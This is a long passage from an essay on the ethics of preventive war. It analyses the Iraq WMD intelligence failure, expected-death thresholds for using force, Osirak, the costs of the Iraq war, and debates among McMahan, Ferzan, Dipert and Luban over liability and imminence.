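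The timing supports the commission on the most important point. The agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat because of Curveball's reports in 2000, before Bush took office. In 2001, well before the 2002 campaign for war, the CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The analysts also seem to have been sincere. In August 2003, after months of unsuccessful searching, Tenet still wrote that "we stand by the judgments" in the estimate (*Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 2003). Foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the services shared reports and could confirm one another's mistakes.

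Still, asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a limited test, because people may not notice that they are being less critical of a conclusion their superiors expect. The commission reported that the agencies did not encourage scepticism about the accepted view. An Energy Department analyst told it that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme, but he also denied that anyone had pressured the department. Both statements can be true, because officials may withhold an answer they know would be unwelcome without being told to.

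The commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence, as the Arms Control Association noted. The Senate committee examined this in a 2008 report, from which most of its Republican members dissented. The report found that officials' statements about Iraq's weapons mostly matched the agencies' judgements but often left out the agencies' doubts and disagreements. It also found that the intelligence did not support statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

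British investigators reached similar conclusions about their own government. Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but it criticized the government for publishing a dossier on Iraq's weapons without adequately explaining how limited the intelligence was. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that neither the intelligence chiefs nor policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons or programmes.

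Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who studied the failure, thought some of these criticisms owed too much to hindsight. All analysts, including those who turn out to be right, use what they already believe to interpret new evidence. Given Saddam's record, it was more plausible in 2002 that he was hiding weapons than that he had secretly destroyed them and was still obstructing inspectors. Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion. He thought politics had contributed more to their excessive certainty than to the conclusion itself.

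Jervis's argument is strongest for chemical and biological weapons, where even the commission accepted that suspicion was reasonable. It is weaker for the nuclear programme, because the agencies could have identified the tubes correctly from information they already had, and the inspectors had identified them by March 2003. An estimate that Iraq probably had some chemical weapons, and that there was no good evidence of a revived nuclear programme, would still have been partly wrong. But it would have made it much harder to argue against giving the inspectors a few more months.

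## How likely and how grave must a threat be before force is justified?

No single probability of attack is high enough to justify war in every case. Whether war is justified also depends on how many people the attack would kill, how many the war would kill, how much of the danger the war would remove, and what else the state could do. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible can combine these factors in a short calculation. The calculation ignores whether the people killed had done anything to lose their right not to be attacked, but it shows how easily an error about one fact can reverse the conclusion.

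### Counting lives

Suppose that State A fears an attack by State B. A can go to war or rely on the best alternative, perhaps inspections backed by sanctions. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that B will attack if A does nothing.
- *H* is the number of people the attack would kill.
- *C* is the number of people A's own action would kill.
- *e* is the share of the risk that A's action would remove.

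If A goes to war, it should expect C_war deaths from the war itself, plus those from whatever danger the war fails to remove, which come to (1 − e_war) × p × H. The same sum for the alternative is C_alt + (1 − e_alt) × p × H. If the war would remove more of the risk than the alternative, it costs fewer lives only when

p > (C_war − C_alt) / ((e_war − e_alt) × H)

If the war would kill more people and work no better, no value of p could justify it.

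In a hypothetical example, B's attack would kill 1,000,000 people. A war would kill 200,000 and remove 80 percent of the risk of attack, while inspections and sanctions would kill 10,000 and remove 50 percent. War would therefore kill 190,000 more people than inspections and sanctions, but if B were otherwise certain to attack, it would prevent 300,000 more deaths from the attack. A would have to be about 63 percent sure of the attack before war became the better choice.

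The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | How likely the attack must be |
|---|---|
| No change | 63% |
| A's only alternative is to do nothing | 25% |
| War removes 70% of the risk, not 80% | 95% |
| War kills 400,000 people, not 200,000 | No probability is high enough |
| A counts only its own dead: 5,000 in the war, none otherwise | 1.7% |
| The attack would kill all 8 billion people alive | 0.008% |

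A government can justify war on much weaker evidence if it ignores containment as an alternative. It therefore mattered a great deal whether Cheney was right that containment had failed, because if containment removed none of the risk, war was properly compared with doing nothing. A government can also reach a very low threshold for war, without deceiving anyone, by not counting the harm to foreigners.

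Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, made a similar calculation in 2004. The blog post *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) quotes it with derision. In his example, an enemy has a 0.5 chance of attacking and would do damage of 100, so the expected loss is 50. Extra defences costing 15 would cut that loss to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike would cost only 5 and eliminate the danger, which makes it "cost-justified". Posner's historical example is Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936.

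The arithmetic is correct, but Posner assumed that the strike would cost little and be certain to work. His strike costs less than the extra defences, so it would be preferable to them even if the enemy had no intention of attacking. If the strike cost 40, the defences would be the better choice.

His son Eric Posner, a law professor, applied this kind of reasoning to the law on self-defence. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) modelled how states decide whether to use force against "rogue" states, and argued that under certain conditions the law might properly allow self-defence before a threat is imminent. The calculation above supports them in part, because a rule that always requires imminence will sometimes lead to more deaths. But a looser rule would save lives only if governments counted everyone's losses when they applied it, and a government that counts only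 its own dead will go to war far too readily.

The cost of the alternative, deterrence, may also grow over time. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* describes one path to war in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. A state pays for deterrence every year, so a war that costs far more than one year of containment may cost less than thirty years of it. The comparison is fair only if the cost of the war is also counted over thirty years, including any occupation or civil war that follows the invasion.

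### Very large stakes and very small chances

If B's attack could kill everyone, A needs to think the chance of it is only about 1 in 12,600 (0.008 percent) to justify force. Intelligence agencies cannot distinguish such a chance from one in a million, so in practice almost any suspicion would be enough. *Invading the Moon* (Healy 2004) mocked Richard Posner's method by using a tiny probability and a limitless harm to justify attacking the moon.

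Part of the problem is that the example includes the risk of extinction on only one side. Suppose the war itself had one chance in 10,000 of killing everyone. That would add 800,000 expected deaths to its death toll, and the threshold would rise about fivefold. When both war and waiting could end in the same catastrophe, the other deaths hardly affect the result, which depends mainly on whether war would reduce the total chance of catastrophe more than the alternative would.

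The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows why a government has to weigh the risk of using force against the risk of not using it. Huntsman, a US Air Force major, points out in the master's thesis *Just Strike* (2018) that the Soviet missiles in Cuba would have made an attack on the United States more destructive and shortened the warning time. The risk of inaction therefore rose even if the Soviet Union was no more likely to attack than before. But an American airstrike would probably have led to a global nuclear war, which would have been much worse than having the missiles nearby.

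Huntsman also considers maximin, a more cautious rule by which a commander picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, a ship with six people aboard is leaking in the Arctic. The captain refuses to turn back, and the crew can stop him only by killing him within the hour. If they sail on, there is a 20 percent chance that the pump will fail and all six will drown. Under maximin the crew should kill the captain, because one death is better than six. Counting expected deaths narrowly gives the same answer, since sailing on would cause 1.2 deaths on average. Huntsman prefers to give each outcome a moral value, and with his values the two methods disagree. He advises commanders to compare them.

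Maximin leads to the same choice even if the pump has only one chance in a million of failing, because it doesn't depend on probability. It is also of little use to a president choosing between an airstrike and a blockade when either could end in nuclear war.

The "one percent doctrine" gives probability almost as little weight. According to Ron Suskind's account, which Huntsman cites, Vice President Cheney held that if there was even a 1 percent chance that Pakistan was helping al-Qaeda build a weapon of mass destruction, the United States must treat it "as a certainty" in its response. Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by a hundred. In the example above, a war against a 1 percent threat would save 8,000 expected lives compared with doing nothing and kill 200,000 people, twenty-five for each one saved.

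Cheney's instinct was reasonable for responses short of force. A 1 percent chance of losing 1,000,000 lives amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which is a good reason to question scientists, watch shipments and put pressure on a foreign government. If Suskind reported him correctly, his mistake was to ignore the probability when choosing a response. Only about one in a hundred such threats would be real, and a government that treated them all as certain could not tell which to deal with first.

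Blum and Luban (2015), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, argue that states, like individual citizens, must accept some danger as part of living alongside others, and that a state should generally not weigh security threats more heavily than other risks. More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2003, yet nobody proposed doing whatever it took to prevent those deaths. A nuclear attack could do damage that road accidents don't, such as destroying a government, so the two risks need not be given equal weight per life lost. But a government that wants to give an enemy's threats extra weight should be able to say what extra damage they could do.

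### Why most warnings can be false

A's leaders have to estimate p by deciding how much to believe a warning from their intelligence agencies. Even if the warning system is fairly accurate, most of its warnings can be false.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that A watches 1,000 suspects, of whom 2 percent are real threats. Its warning system catches 90 percent of the real threats but also gives a false alarm for 20 percent of the others. It will flag 18 of the 20 real threats and 196 of the 980 harmless suspects. Only 18 of the 214 alarms, or about 8 percent, are right, because there are so many more harmless suspects than real threats.

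For about 63 percent of its alarms to be real, the threshold in the earlier example, A would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20 percent to about 1 percent. It could instead look for confirmation. If three independent systems of the same quality all flagged the same suspect, the chance of a real threat would be about 65 percent. This holds only if the reports are independent. In the assessments of Iraq's weapons, a single fabricator had influenced several judgements that looked separate.

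Saddam Hussein had invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons, so analysts were right to start from a figure higher than 2 percent when they estimated the chance that he still had such weapons. But his record gave them much less reason to expect an unprovoked attack on the United States, because he had never made one. A government that uses the base rate for having weapons to estimate the risk of an attack will greatly exaggerate that risk.

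Nobody knows the error rates for warnings of war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, observes that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real. If one state bombs another's factory and no attack follows, its generals can claim a success and their critics can call the threat a false alarm. Iraq is unusual because the invaders could search the country for weapons afterwards.

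### A near threat and a distant one

The calculation has no place for imminence except as evidence about the other quantities. The philosopher Ezekiel Vergara defends a similar conclusion. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, describes two cases in which a state must strike at once if it is to repel an attack:

- In the first, there is a 5 percent chance that a rival will attack in three days.
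- In the second, there is a 95 percent chance that a rival will attack in ten years.

Vergara argues that theories based on imminence would permit a strike in the first case and forbid it in the second, which he thinks is backwards. He blames what the philosopher Derek Parfit called "bias towards the near", the habit of caring less about something just because it is further off. He would therefore redefine preemption as force against a nearly certain threat, and prevention as force against an uncertain one.

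He then argues that prevention in his sense does not justify war. If State B has a 10 percent chance of invading someday, it has violated nobody's rights yet and probably never will. Attacking it is wrong partly because, like drunk driving, it exposes other people to a serious risk of undeserved harm. A man who buys a knife might become a murderer, but most people who buy knives don't. If he reaches for the knife while shouting threats, there is much stronger evidence that he will attack.

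Vergara is right that a date has no moral importance in itself. But his first case is less convincing than it looks because he doesn't say how many people the attack or the strike would kill. If the attack would destroy a country and A could stop it by disabling one unmanned missile, a 5 percent chance of attack might be enough to justify force. Defenders of imminence also don't have to support a strike in Vergara's first case, since most of them require necessity and proportionality too, and few would say that an attack with a 5 percent chance is about to happen.

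Vergara's second case depends on a forecast that hardly anyone could make. In ten years B's ruler might die, its economy might collapse or the two countries might settle their quarrel. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that something would end the danger, a threat that was certain today would have a 60 percent chance of lasting the decade. To be 95 percent sure that it would last, A would have to believe that the yearly chance was about one in 200. Vergara accepts that such knowledge may be impossible in practice but replies that this does not affect his definition. That is a fair defence of the definition, but under it almost every real threat ten years away belongs to the category that he says cannot justify war.

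### Can the evidence ever be good enough?

The philosopher Randall Dipert was more hopeful about what a state could know. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), he argues that some preventive wars will meet whatever standard of evidence we set. Like McMahan in the example of the enemy's diary, he begins with private self-defence. A neighbour who has attacked your family before and sworn to do it again now has a mortar, and you don't know when he will fire. Dipert thinks you may attack first if your evidence is strong enough.

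His argument about states takes the evidence for ordinary defensive wars as its standard:

1. Many defensive wars of the past were just, even though a government might have known that it was under attack only from a hand-carried letter that someone could have forged.
2. Satellites, intercepted messages and other modern sources can sometimes give better evidence of a future attack than such a letter gave of a past one.
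3. If the weaker evidence was enough to justify a war then, the stronger evidence can be enough now.

The argument is right that even a state that has already been attacked fights mainly to stop the next attack, and so it too relies on a prediction. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* makes the same point, but adds that an attacker who has struck once has shown a willingness to attack. The argument's second step is weaker. The old letter might have been forged, but if it was genuine, the enemy had already crossed the border. Satellite images, however, cannot show a decision that B's leaders have not made yet.

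Dipert expects justified cases to be rare. He wants evidence that is overwhelming and "all but certain", although a graver threat lowers the standard somewhat. The government must also have good reason to trust its sources, based on how often they have been right before. He suggests an accuracy of about 90 percent, a figure he takes from computer simulations of repeated conflict.

Dipert would also count other countries' opinions as evidence. If a state considering an attack cannot persuade friendly states that have their own intelligence services, it has probably misjudged the facts. On Iraq, he counts the opposition of France, Russia, Germany and Mexico against the United States, but thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough. That judgment is generous, because allies who rely on American intelligence cannot independently confirm it.

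Dipert judges the war as a whole less favourably. He thinks it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, but doubts that those weapons alone were a grave enough threat. Nuclear and biological weapons might have been, but the evidence for them almost certainly fell short. He asks only what the evidence supported at the time, so his verdict doesn't rely on what the search teams found later.

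In Dipert's rough formula, the case for war grows with the probability of attack, the harm it would do and the danger of waiting. Each of the three must also pass a minimum, so an enormous harm cannot justify war if its probability is negligible. But a government facing a 5 percent chance of human extinction might then have to hold back, even if it could remove the danger with the loss of only a few lives. People who find that unacceptable will want a lower minimum probability for the worst catastrophes, but they will then have to trust someone to estimate very small probabilities.

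Raising the standard of proof for using force means fewer wars over false alarms but more unanswered threats. Cheng (2011), in *Shaping an Obama Doctrine of Preemptive Force*, would have American policymakers meet a high burden of proof that an enemy will attack unless the United States strikes first. Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, treats rules of evidence as policy choices about which risks to run. Waxman expects the intelligence in the hardest cases to remain open to reasonable debate, however much anyone studies it. If so, Dipert's standard would rule out war in nearly all of those cases.

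### What waiting is worth

Dipert thinks the requirement that a threat be imminent appeals to people mostly because a state can often wait before deciding, and people make fewer mistakes when they have longer to collect information and check their reasoning. On this view, the earlier a state acts, the better its evidence must be, but a being with perfect foresight would gain nothing by waiting.

Extending the earlier example shows how much the extra information is worth. Suppose B will attack only if it is hiding a weapons programme, and A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is hiding one. Expected deaths are 340,000 if A goes to war now and 360,000 under the alternative, so war looks slightly better. But A could first give inspectors six months. Suppose they would find a real programme 80 percent of the time and would never report one that didn't exist.

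If the inspectors find the programme, A can go to war then. If they find nothing, the chance that B has one falls to about 32 percent, and A should stay with inspections and sanctions. Averaged over both results, the expected loss is about 298,000 lives. Waiting therefore saves about 42,000 lives, minus any lost because of the delay, even though A began with enough evidence to prefer war.

Waiting has no benefit if no possible result would change A's mind. Some CIA analysts were close to that position on Iraq, since they took failed searches as a sign that the weapons were well hidden. Waiting is also worth less if B could finish its weapon during the six months or if A could not keep its army ready. In early 2003 the United States had troops waiting in the desert, with summer approaching. But it could have paid to keep them there or bring them back in the autumn, and it could not reverse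 an invasion.

That difference bears on a dispute between Richard Posner and the Australian economist John Quiggin. In *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), Quiggin granted that a perfectly rational decision maker should judge every war separately by its expected consequences. Because people are not perfectly rational, he favoured general rules, including one against preventive war. Readers objected that nobody knows the consequences of either war or peace. Blogging as John Q (2004), Quiggin answered in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* that this symmetry is only apparent and that the case for caution is strong.

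He is right, at least when waiting leaves war possible later. A state that wrongly waits can usually still fight, though perhaps with heavier losses, but it cannot undo the deaths caused by a mistaken invasion. The argument is weakest when B is about to acquire nuclear weapons, because waiting may permanently remove A's option of war.

### Osirak: a cheap strike with a disputed result

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. Dipert nevertheless reports that most observers have since thought it justified. He thinks whether it was justified depends on how likely Iraq was to make an unjust nuclear attack on Israel, how many civilians a later raid would have endangered, and whether the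 fighting might have spread.

Because the raid killed only eleven people, Israel needed very little evidence of danger to justify it, provided it worked. If an Iraqi bomb would have killed 100,000 people and the raid halved the risk of that happening, a risk of about one in 4,500 before the raid would have been enough. The case for the raid therefore depends almost entirely on *e*, the share of the risk that it removed.

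Historians disagree about whether Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor removed any threat. Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm decision to do so. After the raid, Saddam began a secret programme with more money and staff, using enriched uranium, which did not require a large, visible reactor. Dan Reiter also doubted the raid's success. He thought Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to do so unnoticed.

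Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Cheney, who was defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the man who had commanded the Israeli air force during the raid for making the American task easier. But after the war, inspectors discovered a hidden nuclear programme that Iraq had built up since 1981, and Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years if it had not invaded Kuwait.

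Both sides could be partly right. The raid closed one route to a bomb for some years, but it probably made Saddam more determined to find another. Its value for *e* may therefore be positive over five years and negative over fifteen. If *e* was negative overall, the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely, and even certainty that Iraq wanted one would not have justified the raid on these grounds.

### What the Iraq war cost

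Estimates made before the 2003 invasion show how uncertain the cost of a war can be. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, President Bush's chief economic adviser, suggested that a war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. Other officials rejected this as too high, and Rumsfeld gave a figure under $50 billion in January 2003. In a more careful study published before the war, the economist William Nordhaus estimated about $99 billion over ten years if everything went well and more than $1.9 trillion if it did not.

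The actual cost was closer to the pessimistic end of his range. Brown University's Costs of War project calculated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria, and that care for veterans until 2050 would bring the total to about $2.9 trillion. These figures include the later campaign against the Islamic State, but that group grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which had flourished after the invasion.

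Before the war, Medact, a British health charity, forecast between 48,000 and just over 260,000 deaths during the fighting and the three months after it. The invasion itself killed far fewer people, but the violence continued for years. Iraq Body Count, which compiles deaths from news reports and official records, has documented roughly 200,000 civilians killed by violence since 2003. A household survey by Amy Hagopian and colleagues (2013) estimated about 405,000 more deaths by mid-2011 than expected without the war, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000. About 4,500 American service members also died.

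Medact's range of death estimates alone would have left a careful government unsure what to do. In the illustrative example, a war that kills 48,000 people is better than the alternative if the attack is at least about 13 percent likely, while a war that kills 260,000 requires a likelihood of about 83 percent. Supporters of the war could pick a low figure and opponents a high one, even if they agreed about the threat from Saddam.

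Supporters of the invasion could reply that people were dying under containment too. A 1999 UNICEF survey suggested that about 500,000 more Iraqi children had died under sanctions than would have died if earlier trends had continued. If that was true, C_alt was very large and the case for ending sanctions by war was much stronger. But later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the data. Even if the figure had been right, other countries could have relaxed the sanctions without invading.

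A war can also remove only as much danger as there is. Saddam had no stockpiles of banned weapons to destroy and no active nuclear programme to stop. The invasion did end any chance that he would rebuild his weapons after sanctions, which might have become a serious threat to Iran, Israel or Kuwait over twenty or thirty years. A fair calculation would have to weigh that benefit against the new dangers the invasion helped to create, including the Islamic State, which held about a third of Iraq at its height.

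## Is it just to kill people who have not yet threatened anyone?

A preventive war usually begins by killing people who have not attacked anyone, and better evidence about the enemy's plans would not change that. Suppose State A obtains a genuine copy of State B's plan to invade next year, which only B's leaders know about. If A strikes first, it will bomb soldiers asleep in their barracks who have never heard of the plan, and it will probably also kill civilians who live nearby. A calculation of expected deaths counts each of these people the same as a soldier shot while invading A.

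Most people think the men storming the border are different because they are liable, meaning they have done something to lose their right not to be attacked. *Self Defense Without Imminence* (2019), an American law review article, describes three explanations of what makes an attacker liable: his malicious intentions, aggression, or responsibility for creating an unjust threat. At first sight, none of them applies to the sleeping soldiers.

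McMahan, who devised the example of the enemy's diary, favours the explanation based on responsibility. McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, contrasts two ways to justify killing:

- *Liability.* If several men are culpably trying to murder one woman, she may kill all of them if nothing less will save her. She does not wrong them.
- *Necessity.* Killing someone who is not liable can be justified only as the lesser evil. It must save more lives than it takes, and substantially more if the killer intends the death instead of merely foreseeing it. The killer still wrongs the victim and owes compensation.

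Necessity is much harder to establish. In the earlier comparison with inspections and sanctions, war would prevent only about 1.6 deaths for each extra person it killed, even if B were certain to attack. That is enough for someone who only counts lives, but probably not if A intentionally kills large numbers of people who are not liable. McMahan thinks that, after discounting for uncertainty, only a nearly apocalyptic danger could outweigh the deaths a preventive war would cause.

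### Is being dangerous enough?

McMahan imagines a gene combination that gives its carriers a more than 99 percent chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. Doctors find it in a five-year-old boy who torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to confine the boy for life, as we might quarantine someone with a dangerous disease. But confinement would be an injustice to him, and society would have to make his life as normal and happy as it could.

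If McMahan is right, a reliable forecast does not make anyone liable to be killed. The 95 percent chance that Vergara's rival state will attack in ten years may be a good reason for emergency measures, but the rival's soldiers have not lost any rights because of it. They are in one respect more innocent than the boy, since many of them will have left the army before any attack.

Traditional just war theory permits attacks on soldiers because they pose a threat to others. On this view, soldiers in peacetime pose no threat, which is why Walzer called their activities legitimate, and a preventive war would have no legitimate targets. McMahan rejects this account of who may be attacked because it would also protect people who are plotting murder.

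### Conspirators who have begun to plan

Criminal law often punishes people for conspiring to commit a crime before they carry it out. If the members of a gang have agreed to rob a bank and started preparing, the police don't have to wait for them to enter it. McMahan points out that the law still requires the conspirators to have done something. It does not punish people merely because they are statistically likely to rob banks.

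In McMahan's example of the man facing paralysis, the enemy's diary is good evidence of the planned murder. But working out the murder in detail is also the first step in committing it, so the enemy is liable in a way that the boy is not. Leaders who plan an unjust invasion are liable for the same reason. McMahan thus accepts that active preparation creates liability, at least for the people who knowingly prepare.

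McMahan also thinks intention alone can be enough. Suppose the enemy has written nothing and made no arrangements, but has firmly decided to kill you once you are helpless. His decision has greatly increased your risk of being murdered. If one of you must be harmed, McMahan thinks it should be the person who wrongfully created the risk. He extends this to someone who is still considering a murder and has raised the victim's risk from almost nothing to 10 percent.

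It is hard to accept that killing people who are only considering a murder is just. If ten people each had a 10 percent chance of committing one, killing them all would, on average, save one victim and kill nine people who would have harmed nobody. Their thoughts may be blameworthy, but it does not follow that they deserve so little protection. McMahan admits that the question rarely matters in practice, because nobody can detect an intention that has no outward sign.

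An offence already under way can also contribute to liability. McMahan describes a violent, jealous man who is holding his wife captive and will leave for military service in two days. Two days' captivity alone would not justify killing him, but she also reasonably fears that he will kill her before he goes. McMahan thinks it is permissible for her to kill him in his sleep, because the captivity and the risk of murder count together, and holding her captive makes it easier for him to murder her. If his only offence were cheating on his taxes, that would not make him liable, because it is unconnected to the threat to her.

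Applying this reasoning to Iraq, McMahan argues that if Saddam Hussein had possessed a formidable arsenal in 2003, he would have been breaking the ceasefire and increasing the risk to other countries. That might have made Iraq liable to preventive action even if the breach alone could not justify a war. McMahan adds that there was no good reason to believe the weapons existed. That claim is too strong for chemical weapons, where suspicion was reasonable. But even a real stockpile would have shown only that the government had done wrong, without settling whether its soldiers were liable.

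### What does joining an army show?

Planning an invasion can make leaders liable to be killed, but wars mostly kill soldiers. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan considers a case in which the leaders of state B plan to invade state A. Killing them would not help, because their unknown successors already believe that A is hostile, and the assassinations would seem to prove it. A can stop the invasion only by attacking B's soldiers, who know nothing about the plan.

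Wearing a uniform is not enough to make these soldiers liable to be killed. If an American soldier walked onto a Swedish base today and killed a soldier there, it would be murder. The fact that these soldiers will fight later is not enough either. In a long war against a country with universal conscription, pupils in their last years of school will also fight later, and nobody thinks that A may bomb their school.

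McMahan's answer is that unmobilized soldiers can be liable if they meet three conditions:

- They chose to be in the military, even if they did so under pressure.
- They would obey an order to fight in an unjust war.
- Their government will soon give that order unless someone prevents it.

Joining matters because recruits usually promise to obey, and they know that armies sometimes fight unjust wars. McMahan compares them to a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. She is not at fault, but she chose an activity that carries a small risk of killing someone. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way he can survive.

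The comparison is weaker than it could be because the driver's car is already about to hit someone, while the soldiers must still choose to fight. McMahan acknowledges this difference but replies that almost all soldiers obey. He mentions an American colonel who despised the Bush administration for starting the Iraq war but said he would fight in it to the best of his ability. That is good evidence of what soldiers will do, but the boy's gene was also good evidence of what he would do. The soldiers differ from the boy mainly in that they once agreed to join, and many did so for good reasons.

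McMahan accepts that someone who joined a peaceful democracy's army to defend innocent people could, through bad luck, become liable to attack if his leaders later began plotting aggression. But he treats liability as a matter of degree. A volunteer in the army of a dictator with a record of aggression is more liable than the democracy's soldier, so a smaller danger could justify attacking the volunteer. Someone forced into the army at gunpoint is not liable at all.

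Even under McMahan's conditions, a preventive attack would kill some soldiers who are not liable because they would refuse to fight or would leave before the invasion. Suppose that 15 percent of B's soldiers leave each year and 95 percent of those who remain would obey. If the invasion is one year away, about 81 percent of the soldiers A bombs today would have taken part. If it is five years away, only about 42 percent would have. So even if A's forecast of the invasion is perfect, attacking earlier means that a smaller share of the soldiers it kills are liable.

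McMahan thinks A can still avoid intending the deaths of the innocent soldiers. He imagines a pilot about to bomb troops on their way to a siege. The troops are holding a few civilian hostages and dress them in uniforms. The pilot can no longer tell who is a hostage, but he still has no reason to want the hostages dead. He must judge whether the harm to them is proportionate, as he would if they were hidden in a building. This argument is convincing when there are a few hostages among hundreds of troops. When more than half of those in the barracks are innocent, their deaths become the main harm of the attack, whatever the attacker intends.

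### A guard at an unfinished weapons plant

Suppose a nineteen-year-old conscript serving a two-year term in State B guards a half-built plant that could produce B's first nuclear weapon five years from now. State A plans to bomb the plant tonight, while he is on duty.

On McMahan's account the guard is not liable. He only weakly meets the condition of having chosen to join, because B would have jailed him if he had refused. He will probably have been a civilian for three years by the time the weapon exists, so he is unlikely to help use it. B's leaders may also want the weapon only to deter A, in which case there is no unjust attack for anyone to join.

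A's government might reply that the guard is already helping B prepare. That argument would be serious if B's leaders had decided to use the weapon in an unprovoked attack. Engineers who knew of the decision and kept working would resemble conspirators. The guard contributes too, but he may not know what the building is for, and B could easily replace him. At most he is slightly liable, so A would need a very strong reason to kill him.

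A better reply is that the stakes are high enough to outweigh the harm to him. A wants to destroy the plant and gains nothing from his death. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a raid that lowered its probability by one percentage point would save 1,000 lives in expectation. That could justify bombing the plant even though he is innocent, if A has no less harmful option. A should still choose the hour when the fewest people are there, and it would owe his family compensation.

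The same reasoning is much less favourable to an invasion. If A had to kill 20,000 conscripts like him, the invasion would need to reduce the chance of the attack by 20 percentage points just to save as many lives as it took. Since A would kill many of them intentionally, the reduction would need to be substantially larger. Civilian deaths would raise the requirement further.

McMahan thinks that people who kill out of genuine necessity do not make themselves liable to defensive attack. If he is right, the guard cannot justify shooting back by claiming that the raiders are liable to attack, even though he has done nothing to deserve death. Some philosophers disagree, and the guard's case supports them. It seems unfair to ask a teenager to die without fighting back because a foreign government has calculated that his death is worthwhile.

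Israel's raid on Osirak, which killed eleven people, resembles this case. McMahan uses it as his main example of legitimate prevention, partly because he mistakenly believes that it caused no casualties. Because people died, Israel would have to appeal to necessity, which depends on whether the raid reduced the danger, and that is disputed.

### Does imminence matter in itself?

McMahan's conditions do not require an attack to be imminent. Some lawyers would also drop imminence and require only that force be necessary. The legal scholar Paul Robinson gives the example of a kidnapper who says he will kill his captive in a week. The captive can escape only by killing the kidnapper when he brings food in the morning. Making the captive wait until the kidnapper raises a knife would be absurd, so imminence appears to matter only because it usually shows that force is necessary.

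In *Defending Imminence*, Ferzan replies that the captive may use deadly force because the kidnapper is already violating his rights. The captive could use it even if the kidnapper planned to release him for a ransom. She says the same about a woman whose abusive husband holds her hostage in their home. These cases therefore do not show that people may kill to prevent a future attack when nobody is wronging them now.

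Ferzan also offers a case in which necessity isn't enough to justify killing. A man is having an affair with the wife of a hot-tempered friend who always carries a gun. He reasonably expects her to confess someday, and he knows that his friend will then outdraw and kill him. If necessity were the only test, he could shoot his friend now, before the friend learns of the affair. Ferzan would call this self-preference, not self-defence. In her view, the right of self-defence comes from the other person's aggression, and necessity limits that right. Imminence marks the point at which a danger becomes an aggressive act.

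The philosopher David Rodin, who criticises preventive war in *Preemption*, a volume he edited with Henry Shue, also links self-defence to wrongful aggression. In his view, people lose their right not to be attacked only through their own wrongdoing, so a defender's fear cannot remove it.

The case of the jealous friend shows that some wrongful conduct is required, but not that the attack must be imminent. McMahan's theory would protect the friend too, because he has not planned or decided to hurt anyone. Ferzan herself allows force before an attack is imminent. In a case she takes from another scholar, two hikers are crossing a desert, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other, who is now injured. The attacker walks past him carrying rat poison and promises to poison the next water hole. Ferzan thinks the injured hiker is permitted to kill the attacker now, and she concedes that the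 imminence requirement is sometimes too strict.

Her real disagreement with McMahan is about intentions that nobody has acted on. She thinks they are hard to tell from passing wishes, often depend on other events, and can change. McMahan thinks these are mainly problems of evidence. The dispute rarely matters between states, because a government usually learns of another's intentions from what that other government says or does.

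It matters much more whether the people who will die are the ones who acted wrongly. Ferzan concludes that Iraq had not committed aggression against the United States, so the 2003 war was not self-defence, though with legal authority it might have counted as law enforcement. McMahan's conditions lead to a similar result for Iraq's soldiers. Even if Saddam had possessed the weapons, there was no good evidence that he was about to order an attack on the United States, and his soldiers could not have become liable by joining an attack he had not planned.

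## What happens if every state may judge for itself?

If every state may decide for itself when a distant threat justifies war, wars will probably become more common, even if every government is honest. Each state would have to worry about what its rivals predict it will do, as well as about their weapons. A single preventive war might save lives on balance, but other governments could then claim the same right, and some would use it against threats they had misjudged.

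David Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, bases his argument on this danger. Luban, an American philosopher of law, assesses a rule about war by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He thinks a general permission for preventive war fails this test for three reasons, none of which assumes bad faith:

- *It allows too many wars.* Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned in 2002 that India and Pakistan could each use such a rule to attack the other. Luban adds Israel and Syria, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the two superpowers during the Cold War.
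- *It depends on judgement where judgement is poor.* Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and leaders seldom think clearly when the stakes are very high. Even the rival's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years.
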